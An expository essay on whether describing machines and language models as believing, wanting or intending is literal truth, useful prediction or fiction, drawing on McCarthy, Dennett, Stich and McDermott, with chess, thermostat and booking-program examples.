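# Saying that computers and AI systems believe, want and intend: harmless description or misleading fiction

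## What is in dispute when people say a machine believes or wants

People often describe machines with words they learned to use about one another. They say that a thermostat thinks the room is cold, that a chess program wants to win, or that a chatbot knows the answer. Descriptions that use words such as believe, know, want, try and intend are called intentional language. These words come from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs, desires and other mental states. An example is saying that Anna took an umbrella because she thought it would rain.

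Scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1940s over whether words like "believe" and "want" fit machines. For most of that time they argued about thermostats, chess programs and computer operating systems. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the argument has mainly been about programs that hold conversations and produce sentences about themselves such as "I believe" and "I want".

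Two related terms are easily misunderstood. In philosophy, intentionality means being about something. A belief that it will rain and a fear that it will are both about the weather, and intending to act is only one case among many. Anthropomorphism means describing or treating something non-human as if it had human characteristics. These need not be beliefs or goals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) also includes emotions, motivations and social capacities. People often use the word as an accusation, but whether the practice is a mistake is part of what the two sides dispute.

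### Three questions about one sentence

When someone says that a program wants to win, people can disagree about whether the sentence is true, whether it helps anyone predict or repair the program, and what it leads hearers to believe. The sentence could be false or misleading and still be useful in these ways.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, made an early distinction between whether such descriptions are true and whether they are useful. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) called an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine that it expresses about a person. He called it useful when it helps people understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. His "legitimate" is close in meaning to "true", and his abstract uses the plainer word "correct". The philosopher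 Henry Shevlin makes a different distinction in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), asking whether current AI systems have mental states and, separately, whether it is appropriate for users to attribute such states to them. "Appropriate" covers both how useful a description is to the speaker and what impression it gives others, and a description can do well on one and badly on the other.

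McCarthy's thermostat shows how a sentence that ascribes beliefs to a machine might be true but of little use. He credited the thermostat with three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or all right) and one goal. He defended the ascription as legitimate, partly to provoke people who thought it sloppy, but said that nobody needs it to understand a thermostat. Such a sentence can also be useful while its truth remains open. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, a draft for general readers, McCarthy (1983) considered a customer who says that a cash machine refuses him cash because it knows his account is empty. McCarthy saw no need to credit the machine with that thought as its reason, but its designers built it to act as if it had the thought, and a customer who wants cash in future does well to treat it accordingly.

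People also use intentional sentences as guesses when repairing machines. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house grew too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was. Both guesses were wrong. A stuck valve had kept the downstairs controller from shutting off the hot water, and it took a plumber to find the problem. McCarthy made a stronger case for such guesses with time-sharing systems, the programs that divide one computer among many users. If such a system will not run a user's program, a technician might guess that it believes the user has just had a turn or has used up his quota. The technician can often test these guesses while understanding very little about how the system works inside.

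Inspecting a machine won't reveal what people come to believe when they hear that it thinks or knows something. McCarthy quoted the instructions for an electric blanket, which warned that a control placed on a radiator would "think" the whole room was hot. He approved, and thought the manufacturer could have dropped the quotation marks. It is hard to imagine that this wording led any buyer to believe the blanket had a mind. "The AI system knows the answer" is more likely to mislead. Freire and colleagues, drawing on the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, suggest saying instead that the system's output contains the answer, which does not imply that the system understands it. The two versions may be equally useful for predicting what will appear on the screen, but a hearer could easily take the first to mean that the system has some grasp of why the answer is right and would notice if it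 were wrong.

Some intentional sentences fail on every count. McCarthy's example was the user who shouts that a terminal hates him and then hits it.

### The booking program, read four ways

McCarthy opened his paper with a harder case, in which a traveller complains about a reservation program. The traveller says that the machine "knows I want a reservation to Boston" and can supply one, "but it won't". McCarthy asked when it might be legitimate to say this. The complaint ascribes to the program knowledge of what the traveller wants, the ability to provide it, and something like a refusal. To make the facts definite, we can suppose that the program has stored the traveller's request, that its files list free seats, and that a rule in its code withholds tickets from anyone with an unpaid bill.

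Taken literally, the complaint is true if the program really has the states it ascribes. What that requires depends on one's account of belief. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) cites the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account, on which a believer needs an internal state with the right content and with the causal role that folk psychology gives to beliefs. The stored request is a candidate, because it concerns the traveller's wish for a seat to Boston and drives the search for one. A critic will reply that this record does one job in one program, which is far less than a belief does in a person, where it can also affect packing, apologising to a colleague and choosing a book for the flight. According to interpretivism, to have a belief or desire is to be well interpreted, on the evidence of behaviour, as having it, so whether the complaint is literally true depends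 on how well the ascription makes sense of what the program does. Someone who accepts the complaint as literally true on either account is a realist about the program's knowledge.

The traveller can also use the complaint to make predictions without deciding whether it is true. Because the program knows about his request, entering it again will not help, and because it has a seat to give, neither will trying another flight. He should look for whatever would change the outcome, which in this case is paying the bill. Instrumentalism is the view that we should ask only that such descriptions be useful in this way. Many readers have given an instrumentalist reading to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system from what it would be rational to do, given its beliefs and goals.

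Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, compares the instrumentalist to a person who accepts a premise for the sake of argument without believing it. But he doubts that attribution in general is so free of commitment. On his analysis, attributing a belief to a robot already means holding certain beliefs about the robot, so it is unclear how anyone could do it without any commitment about what the robot is like. Datteri also quotes an opposing remark by the researchers Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke, who knew of no evidence that people's opinions about the reality of a robot's mental states affect their ability to predict its behavior. He replies that the lack of evidence is a reason to investigate.

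A third reading, fictionalism, treats the complaint as make-believe. On this view, intentional descriptions of machines are literally false but useful in the way that a story can be. The traveller talks as though a clerk behind the screen has heard the request and is being difficult. Within that story some remarks are right and others wrong; it would be wrong to say that the clerk had misheard Boston as Austin. People slip into such stories easily. In a well-known experiment by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, which Freire and colleagues describe, participants watched triangles and circles move about and reported pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Writers on the subject usually assume that the participants did not believe the triangles had minds. A fictionalist and an instrumentalist may give the traveller identical advice, but the instrumentalist takes no position on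 whether the program knows anything, while the fictionalist says that it knows nothing.

Finally, one can treat the complaint as an error and say instead that the program holds a record of the request and a list of free seats, and that a rule blocks the ticket. Deflationism is the view that all intentional descriptions of a given class of machines are misplaced. In this example the replacement loses nothing because the reader has been told how the code works, but a real traveller has not read the code. McCarthy's main defence of mental words was that they express what an outsider can find out about a machine's state, so a deflationist needs to give the outsider another way to say this.

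Deflationism is easy to confuse with eliminativism, a much broader view. Eliminativists hold that beliefs and desires do not exist, in people or machines, and that a better theory will replace talk of them. The booking complaint mentions both a machine's knowledge and a human want. A deflationist about booking programs rejects only "it knows", whereas an eliminativist also rejects "I want". Authors use these terms differently. Datteri, for example, uses "eliminativism" for the belief that robots have no mental states, which is deflationism in this report's terms.

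### What "inflationism" means

The meaning of "inflationism", the opposite of deflationism, is even less settled. Grzankowski and colleagues define inflationism about conversational AI as the view that at least some attributions of mentality to it are "accurate or appropriate". In a different abstract of the same paper, under the names of Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues (2025), inflationists "endorse the truth" of such ascriptions, which is a stronger commitment. Palminteri and Pistilli (2025), in *The Cognitive Biases Behind Inflationary and Deflationary Claims about Large Language Models*, use "inflationary" for claims that these systems are a significant step towards artificial general intelligence, or even towards machine consciousness. Applying that meaning to Grzankowski and colleagues would misrepresent them, since they defend talk of belief and desire but urge caution about consciousness.

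In the wide sense used from here on, an inflationist holds that at least some intentional descriptions of machines are accurate or appropriate. Some inflationists think that the machine really has the states, and others accept only the talk. A fictionalist who recommends the make-believe therefore counts as an inflationist, although she agrees with the deflationist that the sentences are false. Shevlin gives the options separate names. On the "mindless machines" view, intentional descriptions of current systems are false and inappropriate. On the "mere roleplay" view, they are false but may still be appropriate. On the "minimal cognitive agents" view, the systems may warrant limited attributions of belief-like and desire-like states, as a matter of degree.

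Few people take the same side on every mental capacity. Grzankowski and colleagues observe that most writers argue about a particular one, so someone can be a deflationist about a program's understanding of language and have no general thesis about its goals.

### Language models

Most of the recent argument concerns language models, programs trained to predict the next piece of text. Developers split a very large body of human writing into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments ("strawberry" might become "str", "aw" and "berry"). They then adjust the numbers inside the program until it assigns a high probability to the token that comes next in a given stretch of text. To generate text, the program selects a token, adds it to the text so far and repeats. This first round of training produces a base model, which will continue almost any text in almost any voice and, as Shevlin notes,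 tends to drift from one voice to another. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on conversations and on human judgements of its answers. Typically a second program learns from those judgements to estimate which answers people prefer, and developers then train the model to produce answers that score well. The result is a fairly stable persona, the character that the model's text presents, usually a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Before the final answer, many models also generate intermediate tokens, which developers often call reasoning or thinking. Commercial assistants can also search the web and operate other software.

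Unlike a booking program, an AI assistant readily produces sentences such as "I think" and "I want", but these are weak evidence that it thinks or wants anything. People write about their beliefs and feelings all the time, so a program trained on their writing would produce such sentences whether or not it had any beliefs. Shevlin concludes that we should not take these self-descriptions at face value, but allows that some of them may be true.

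### Why consciousness is a separate question

Writers on machine belief usually set aside the question of whether a machine is conscious, that is, whether it has experiences such as feeling pain or seeing red. One reason is that psychologists speak of unconscious attitudes, motives and biases without apparent contradiction. Shevlin points out that researchers who study animal behaviour also explain what creatures from chimpanzees to insects do in psychological terms, without assuming that the creatures are conscious. Grzankowski and colleagues add that some plausible accounts of belief and desire, such as Fodor's, require little of a system, whereas many theorists think that consciousness requires a richly integrated mind.

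There is also a practical reason to debate belief without waiting for a theory of consciousness, since none is generally accepted and agreement might take a long time. Freire and colleagues cite a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 1 per cent chance that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, a 25 per cent chance that they would by 2034 and a 70 per cent chance by 2100. A researcher could consistently give those answers and also say that a chess program wants to protect its queen.

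The philosopher John Searle, for one, rejected the separation. He held that a system that could not be conscious could not have genuine intentionality, that is, states that are really about anything. Shevlin grants that his own discussion will seem incomplete to anyone with so demanding an account. Someone who agrees with Searle and is sure that the booking program has no experiences can reject the literal reading of the traveller's complaint as false without examining what the program has stored or what it does.

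## Purposeful machines and Dennett's three stances, 1943 to 1981

An older approach to machines and mental words looks only at what a machine does. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to say which machines have purposes without considering what they are made of or how they are organised inside. Wiener, a mathematician, had been working with Bigelow on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the paper grew out of that work and was central to founding cybernetics, a new field that studied complex systems.

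"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls behaviour purposeful when an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to something else. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition. It works by negative feedback, using signals from the target to detect how far off course it is and steering to reduce the error. The paper does not count all machines as purposeful. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands don't move towards a particular final position, and makers design roulette wheels to favour no number.

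This way of talking led them to suggest that the main function of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. A machine that overcorrects swings further and further past its target, and patients with disease of the cerebellum do something very similar when they lift a glass of water to their mouths.

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) objected that their definitions were far too broad. They had defined behaviour as any change in an object with respect to its surroundings, so a motionless object would behave whenever things moved around it. Their definition of purpose would likewise give a goal to a roulette wheel when someone adds a weight to it, and to a clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal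 of a lifeless machine without tacitly bringing in a person's purpose.

Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in the 1943 paper, but they accepted that the weighted wheel was purposeful, along with the compass needle. This made their position consistent, but calling a torpedo purposeful tells us very little if compass needles are purposeful too. Taylor's examples don't count against the narrower idea of control by feedback, because neither the wheel nor the broken clock corrects its errors. That idea still leaves out something that "believe" and "want" can express. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had pointed out in 1918 that a person can hunt for a pin when there is no pin. No signals come from the missing pin, so to explain the search we have to mention what the person wants and what he thinks he might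 find.

Turing (1950), one of the founders of computer science, thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and preferred to ask whether a computer could pass for a person under questioning. But he expected that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". People do now speak this way, as he predicted, but others still contradict them.

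### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Daniel Dennett asked when such talk helps someone predict what a machine will do. In *Intentional Systems*, he defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it (Dennett, 1971), so a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it. His main example was a chess computer, whose opponent can choose among three strategies, or stances.

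From the physical stance, one predicts an object's behavior using its physical state and the laws of nature. People do this when they say that a branch will break under the snow, or that a computer will do nothing because it isn't plugged in. In principle, someone could predict a chess computer's reply by tracing the effects of the incoming energy through the machine to the printed move, but in practice there are far too many variables. Dennett thought that malfunctions could be predicted only from this stance.

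The design stance ignores what the parts are made of and relies on what each part is for. A typist who expects a bell as the carriage nears the margin relies on the bell doing its job and need not know how it works. Someone who knows a chess program can predict its reply by following its instructions. These predictions can be more or less detailed, depending on whether one divides the computer into transistors and switches or into a few larger parts that generate strategies and test their consequences.

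This second stance is ambiguous. Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, observe that Dennett often treats designers' intentions as irrelevant. An old iron bought to hold a door open is a doorstop, whatever its maker had in mind. Yet when he discusses the chess computer, the stance seems to rely on knowing how its programmers intended it to work, which requires treating them as rational people with beliefs and goals. Vermaas and colleagues therefore propose two design stances, one that considers only the functions of the parts and one that also considers a designer's reasons.

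From the intentional stance, the opponent assumes that the computer has certain information and goals, and works out its most rational move. The information includes the positions of the pieces, and the goals include checkmate and lesser aims such as winning pieces. The rules of chess limit how the computer can pursue these goals. The prediction may also depend on what the computer has stored about its opponent, for instance that she cannot see four moves ahead. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and that the intentional stance was therefore the opponent's best hope of winning.

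Dennett called it "a small step" from speaking of information and goals to speaking of beliefs and desires. His reason was that the computer must be able to use the information it stores when it selects a move. A man who owns an encyclopaedia in a language he cannot read, by contrast, possesses its information, if at all, only in a sense too weak to help him decide anything.

### A pragmatic choice, and an innocent anthropomorphism

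Dennett called the choice of stance pragmatic and "not intrinsically right or wrong". A person can adopt the intentional stance to play chess against the computer, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it, without contradicting herself. She can also refuse to treat it as having goals, and "accept its checkmates". Dennett thought that doubts about whether the computer really has beliefs were misplaced, because his definition of an intentional system does not say that it has them. Our predictions will be the same whether we call what we ascribe to it beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots".

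Taking the intentional stance also involves no commitment about how a system works inside. In a later example of Dennett's, engineers build two robots to act like a woman called Mary. Ruth runs the same program as Mary, while Sally produces the same responses by a quite different method. Someone who ascribes Mary's beliefs to both robots will predict their actions equally well. So a successful intentional prediction does not confirm any particular account of how a system works, as Dennett had said in 1971. For example, an opponent who correctly predicts ten of the chess computer's moves in a row has good evidence that it plays sensible chess, but almost none about how it finds its moves.

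Dennett's phrase "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing" comes from the same paper, though he applied it to imaginary creatures, not computers. He imagined finding things on a distant planet that move about, multiply and seem to react to events, but may be unlike us in every other way. If natural selection has shaped them, they will mostly respond in ways that help them survive and reproduce. We can then work out what threatens and sustains them, ascribe to them desires that suit their needs and beliefs that suit their surroundings, and predict what they will do. According to Dennett, this is innocent because we carry over only the ideas of rationality, perception and action. We need not suppose that the creatures share any human hopes, pleasures or weaknesses, or even that they eat or sleep.

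The same defence can be made for the chess computer. Saying that it wants to protect its queen ascribes a goal and some information to it, without implying that it would be upset to lose the queen. But the defence works only when speakers and hearers keep to this limited meaning, and people normally learn the word "want" from cases in which disappointment is possible. Dennett warned that a chess computer's rationality is "pinched and artificial", since no human being or animal is simply a machine for playing chess.

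### When the strategy works and when it fails

Dennett expected the intentional stance to be useful when two conditions hold. We must have reason to assume that the system's design is optimal for its goals, or close enough in practice, and we must doubt that we can practically predict its behavior from its design or physical state. Natural selection can give us reason to assume that an animal is well designed, and skilled programming can do the same for a computer. A thermostat meets only the first condition, which is why McCarthy could ascribe beliefs to it while adding that nobody needs to.

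Even then, Dennett called the predictions "very precarious". They can fail in several ways, which are easy to illustrate from chess:

- The machine breaks down. If a part overheats and the computer prints nothing, no study of the position would have warned the opponent.
- The machine runs as its programmers wrote it, but the design has a flaw. Perhaps the program takes every undefended pawn, even when the pawn is bait.
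- The predictor does not know what information or goals the machine has. The owner may have set it to play for a draw.
- The information and goals are known, but they do not single out one best move.
- There is a best move, but the predictor is a weaker player than the machine and cannot find it.

False information does not belong on this list. If the opponent knows the computer has recorded a bishop on the wrong square, she can predict the blunder that would be reasonable if the bishop were there.

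Dennett noted that when a prediction about someone fails, we usually start by revising the information or goals we attributed to him, deciding that he must not have heard or must care less about money than we thought. We doubt his reasoning only after repeated failures. If a creature infers B from "A" and "if A then B" on some subjects but not others, we can replace the general rule with a list of the subjects on which the creature follows it. But each repair makes prediction more cumbersome, and eventually we are describing how the creature works, which is the design stance.

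This freedom to adjust means that someone who chooses the beliefs and goals after the event can make almost any move look rational. The psychologist B. F. Skinner suspected that claims about beliefs were empty for this sort of reason. Dennett replied by predicting that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. That prediction could turn out false, so it is not empty. But Dennett agreed with Skinner that such predictions cannot be the foundation of psychology, since they take intelligence for granted. He compared an explanation of this kind to a loan, which the theorist has to repay by showing how parts that need no intelligence produce the intelligent behaviour.

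### A chess position in bits

We can calculate how much these conditions matter. Information theorists measure surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of learning how a fair coin landed. If we gave an event the probability *p* and it happens, our surprise is log₂(1/*p*) bits.

Suppose a chess program has 30 legal moves, and its opponent assumes it will obey the rules but has no idea which move it will play. She gives each move a probability of 1/30, so whichever it plays will carry log₂ 30, or about 4.9, bits of surprise.

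Now suppose that her bishop has just captured the program's knight, and that exactly one move captures the bishop in return. Chess players call such a recapture forced, although other moves are legal, because any other move leaves the program a piece down. She reasons that the program has the goal of keeping its pieces and the information that it can recapture, so she gives the recapture a probability of 90 per cent. At that probability, it carries only 0.15 bits of surprise. The other 10 per cent allows for a breakdown, a flaw in the program or a better move that she has missed. If she spreads it evenly over the other 29 moves, each would carry about 8.2 bits. If her 90 per cent is accurate, her average surprise is just under 1 bit, down from 4.9.

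In another position the program might have eight equally good moves. Its opponent can rule out the other 22, but she still has 3 bits of uncertainty, which she can't reduce by thinking further about what is rational. If the program always plays the first good move on its list, someone who has read the code can use the design stance to predict its move exactly.

Someone who wrongly assumes that a machine is rational can predict its behaviour less well than someone who has no idea what it will do. Suppose that a flaw makes the program overlook many recaptures, but its opponent still expects them with 90 per cent confidence. If the program recaptures less than about 41 per cent of the time, she will be more surprised on average than someone who treats all 30 moves as equally likely. Researchers have since developed formal tests of when ascribing goals to a system improves prediction.

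A player facing a much stronger program may be unable to guess its next move and yet be almost certain that it will win. If such programs beat players of her strength in 99 games out of 100, a win for the program carries less than 0.02 bits of surprise. She can predict the win without finding the winning moves herself, as long as she assumes that the program is trying to win and is better than she is at finding them.

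This prediction can often be made from past results alone, without mentioning a goal. But if the owner sets the program to lose, to encourage a child, someone who knows about the new goal will predict a loss even though past results suggest a win.

### Stich's objection: real thinkers make mistakes

The philosopher Stephen Stich thought that Dennett had tied belief too closely to rationality. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay first published in 1981, Stich (2011) understood Dennett's intentional system as one that believes, wants and does just what it ought to. Such a system would believe everything that follows from its beliefs and would never contradict itself. People do not meet this standard, and we have no trouble saying so.

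Stich imagined an astronaut who sets his controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. Perhaps the computer was down and he miscalculated the setting by hand, or perhaps he forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. These are ordinary explanations, but neither makes sense if the astronaut is ideally rational. Desires can also fall short of ideal rationality. A man who knows that chocolate will give him a week of painful hives can still want the chocolate bar at the checkout.

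Dennett had anticipated part of this in 1971. He wrote that when a person avows contradictory beliefs, "there is no coherent Intentional description of such an impasse", and we have to turn to another stance. He refused to build an allowance for error into the concept of belief, saying this would be like adding a rule to chess that allows up to a certain number of illegal moves per game.

Stich called this the hard line, and answered it with the example of a boy who runs a lemonade stand and gives him two cents too little change. Stich does not suppose that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that he wants to cheat. He first thinks that the boy is not yet good at sums. This seems right, and it is useful, because it suggests that the boy will make more mistakes with larger orders. Stich allowed that stranger failures are different. Suppose a safety worker has memorised the instruction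 to evacuate when the red light flashes, is paying attention and sees it flash, but says it just never occurred to him to order the evacuation. We then begin to look for a hidden motive, or to wonder whether we understand him at all.

Dennett had also suggested that natural selection would keep real creatures close to the ideal. Stich replied that selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids every similar food may acquire many false beliefs about poison and live longer as a result. Even a method that usually gives true answers may be invalid. Similarly, programmers who keep whichever version of a chess program wins most often may end up with rules of thumb that fail badly in unusual positions.

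In "Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology" (1981), Dennett took a more moderate position. He agreed that nobody predicts their neighbours' behaviour from an ideal of reason alone, and that we correct our predictions with generalisations learned from experience. But he insisted that these generalisations are "laid over a fundamental generative and normative framework". Elsewhere he described a spectator who predicts that a chess player will forget about a knight once his opponent moves her queen. Dennett accepted that people make such predictions in terms of beliefs, but he called them "loose-jointed" and expected that anyone who made them rigorous would turn them into predictions from the design or physical stance.

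Stich preferred the softer line but saw no need to base it on an ideal of rationality. In his view, we measure other people against ourselves. To say that someone believes it is raining is to say that he is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say "It is raining" sincerely. This explains why we can easily describe familiar mistakes but can hardly describe bizarre ones. Stich also doubted that we know what it means to say that a system ought to have a certain belief. He asked whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right, that there is food there, or only that flicking its tongue will bring something tasty into its mouth.

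Stich's examples refute the claim that talk of belief breaks down as soon as reasoning does. They leave intact Dennett's practical advice to start by assuming the chess computer plays well and to lower that estimate as flaws appear. The question about the frog also causes little trouble in chess, because the rules and the goal of checkmate largely settle what the program ought to do. It is harder to set aside for a system with many goals or unclear ones. Dennett's softer position keeps rationality as a first guess, but anyone predicting a system must also learn which mistakes it tends to make. Our lifelong experience of human mistakes may help little with a chess program, since there is no reason to expect it to overlook a knight because a queen has moved.

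The two accounts also differ about systems that make no mistakes. According to Stich, we become reluctant to ascribe a belief when the inferences surrounding it differ greatly from our own. A chess program may use the information that its queen is under attack flawlessly, yet be unable to infer that queens are chess pieces or that its opponent will be pleased. On Stich's account, this is a reason to hesitate before saying the program believes its queen is under attack. Dennett would not hesitate, since we can predict the program's next move by ascribing that belief to it.

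Stich also objected to Dennett's treating beliefs as mere aids to calculation. Dennett had conceded in 1980 that we would change our minds about some "people" if we discovered that they were organic puppets controlled remotely by Martians. Stich pointed out that the puppets would be as predictable as before, and so would still be intentional systems by Dennett's definition. If we would still deny that they had beliefs, then our ordinary concept of belief must depend partly on what goes on inside. In 1991 Dennett gave a more realist account, in which beliefs are real patterns in behaviour. The puppet example does not affect which move someone playing a chess computer should expect, but it matters to anyone who wants to infer from the computer's predictability that it literally believes something.

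## Programmers argue over mental words, 1976 to 1989

Dennett wrote about a chess computer from its opponent's point of view. Programmers also use mental words, some of them inside their programs. They name each routine, or block of instructions, and each piece of stored data. The names don't affect how the computer runs, so programmers can choose them to suit human readers. In the 1970s, artificial intelligence researchers often chose names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL.

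AI researcher Drew McDermott thought that naming parts of programs after mental abilities was a major source of the field's simple-mindedness. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) called these names "wishful mnemonics". The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's explains that such a name describes what the programmer would like the program to do, not what it does. A researcher who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND assumes what he has to show, and McDermott thought the person he was most likely to mislead was himself. McDermott suggested that he call the loop G0034 instead, and see whether he can convince himself or anyone else that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

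McDermott applied the same test to stored facts. Some programs recorded that happiness is a state of mind by connecting an item named HAPPINESS to one named STATE-OF-MIND with a link named IS-A. If we rename STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, the program contains only IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott said "looks much more dubious". Eliezer Yudkowsky retells this example in the essay *Truly Part of You* and replaces all three names, which leaves G1071(G1072, G1073). Nobody could tell from this that the program was meant to represent happiness, because its apparent knowledge came from the reader's understanding of the English names.

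Looking unimpressive with meaningless names proves little by itself, since a strong chess program would be just as hard to read that way. But its programmer could still point to the games it wins, while the programmer of the program with the fact about happiness might have no such evidence. Programmers can still use mental words under this test, but they need some evidence other than the meaning readers unintentionally supply. The test does not affect the traveller's complaint about the booking program, because he has never seen the names in its code.

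AI researchers kept using mental words for their programs. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes Phil Agre, who wrote in 1997 that the practical purpose of AI was to build systems "whose operation can be narrated using intentional vocabulary". New techniques brought new words, such as planning and learning. Agre did not think researchers were deliberately deceiving anyone, but he thought the vagueness of the words made a method seem widely applicable, even when using it in a particular case required wildly unreasonable assumptions.

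The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2026), in *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers*, makes a similar complaint about language models. She sees no good reason why researchers called a model's intermediate tokens its "reasoning" (a word they were still disputing in 2025), except that reasoning is what they wished they could see. She thinks such labels were more forgivable when so little worked that everyone could tell the labels were aspirations. Her suggested replacements include "so-called reasoning", which leaves open whether the text is reasoning, and "fake reasoning", which implies that it is not. That claim needs evidence, just as McDermott's researcher needed evidence that his loop understood. Freire and colleagues recommend naming the specific capacities a system has been proven to have, which would be more informative than G0034.

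### Why ascribe beliefs to a program we can read?

McDermott wanted evidence before anyone used a mental word, and McCarthy tried to say what that evidence should be. McCarthy wrote that ascribing beliefs to a machine is most straightforward when we know how it works, as with a thermostat, but most useful when we know very little about how it works.

McCarthy himself raised the objection that if we have the complete listing of a program, we can find out what it will do by simulating it, without ever mentioning belief. He gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs to it anyway, which the booking program can illustrate.

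From the listing we can work out what the program would do in any state, but usually we cannot observe its current state. A clerk may be able to discover only that the program is treating the Boston flight as full, and can report this without mentioning the computer's memory by saying "it believes the flight is full." Simulation might also be a billion times too slow, or we might not know enough about the program's surroundings to simulate it. And no finite number of simulations could establish a general statement, such as that the program never sells a seat on a flight it believes is full.

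The remaining reasons concern the people who read and change programs. They may find a set of beliefs and goals easier to understand than pages of instructions. Those beliefs and goals are also likely to resemble what the designer had in mind, so someone can diagnose a fault as a false belief. They then need to read only enough of the code to see how the program represents that belief and what caused it. Finally, the best way to describe the difference between two programs may be that one believes something the other does not.

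All six of McCarthy's reasons come from limits on what people can observe, calculate or take in. He compared beliefs to the other levels at which engineers describe computers. A programmer can ignore the transistors, because the program and its data completely determine the result. A description in terms of beliefs and goals is less complete, and leaves some of a system's behaviour unpredicted even when its parts follow exact laws. So his reasons make a good case that belief is a useful level of description, but not yet that statements about a machine's beliefs are true.

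### Belief as part of a rough theory

McCarthy blamed many of the difficulties in defining belief on the kinds of definition people had tried. He proposed that some concepts have a meaning only within an approximate theory, and can be no more precise than that theory. His example was an argument between two ski instructors. One says a student would not have fallen if he had bent his knees. The other says he fell because he did not put his weight on the downhill ski. They watch a film and agree that the first was right. McCarthy thought they could agree because they share a theory of skiing in which bending the knees and shifting weight are separate things a skier can change. Neither has to imagine a whole world in which everything else stayed the same.

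He also sketched this in logic. Let *T* be a detailed theory of a machine, perhaps one that describes every circuit, and let *s* be the machine's state according to *T*. Let *T′* be a rougher theory that describes beliefs and goals, with its own states *s′*. The rough theory need not apply all the time. McCarthy wrote atp(*s*, *T′*) for "*T′* applies when the state is *s*", and required that some rough state then correspond to the detailed one:

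∀*s* (atp(*s*, *T′*) → ∃*s′* corr(*s*, *s′*))

Some quantities appear in both theories and must have the same value in each. But the rough theory can also contain quantities that correspond to nothing in the detailed one, and McCarthy thought intentions might be among them. We want to call an output a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. To judge this, we have to change the intention and hold everything else fixed. McCarthy gave the example of a quantity *u* that depends on *x*, *y* and *z*. It equals 3 when all three are 1, and 5 when *x* is 2 and the others are 1. In the theory, then, if all three are 1, *u* would be 5 if *x* were 2. In the real machine, anything that changed *x* might also change *y*. So there may be no state of the circuits that corresponds to "the same machine with a different intention", and a useful concept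 "may seem to vanish if examined too closely".

This lets McCarthy answer a critic who inspects the circuits and reports finding no beliefs. But a definite answer within a theory is of little use if the theory is bad. Two astrologers can agree about what the stars foretell, and McCarthy repeated Dennett's joke that there is also an astrological stance, distinct from the others and worthless. He therefore separated questions within a theory from the question of whether to accept the theory, which depends on how well it fits a large collection of facts.

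### What makes an account of a machine's beliefs a good one

For a particular machine, we can write down which of its states count as believing which sentences. McCarthy called this a predicate *B*(*s*, *p*), which is true when the machine believes the sentence *p* in the state *s*. We choose the language of the sentence for convenience. Nothing in the machine has to resemble the sentence, just as nothing in a dog has to resemble English for us to state its beliefs in English.

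McCarthy thought it impossible to write one such definition for every machine. Instead he proposed criteria for judging any *B* that someone puts forward, which he called a second-order definition. A good *B* ascribes the beliefs that we think the machine would have, and these may well be false. His main criteria were:

- The machine's beliefs include sufficiently obvious consequences of its other beliefs.
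- They change in a reasonable way. New beliefs follow from old ones, or come from observation or from messages, and the whole set does not change too quickly.
- They are as consistent as possible, though we will sometimes have to ascribe contradictory beliefs to machines, as we do to people.
- Some of them can express goals, in the form "It would be good if ...", and the machine does what it believes will achieve those goals.
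- If the machine makes assertions, it believes them, unless we are also ascribing to it a goal that involves lying.
- They are economical. If two accounts explain the same behaviour, we prefer the one with fewer beliefs that change less. This is why we ascribe none to a stone that does nothing.

A machine can meet most of these to varying degrees, so McCarthy did not need the assumption Stich later objected to, that a believer is perfectly rational. Stich's boy at the lemonade stand can believe that he has given the right change even though his beliefs about the coins are inconsistent.

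The criteria do not guarantee a single answer. McCarthy compared the problem to breaking a cipher. Code-breakers never prove that a reading is the only possible one, but almost nobody finds a second reading that makes sense unless the message is very short. He said that if several reasonably good accounts of a machine differ, the machine has only the beliefs that appear in all of them.

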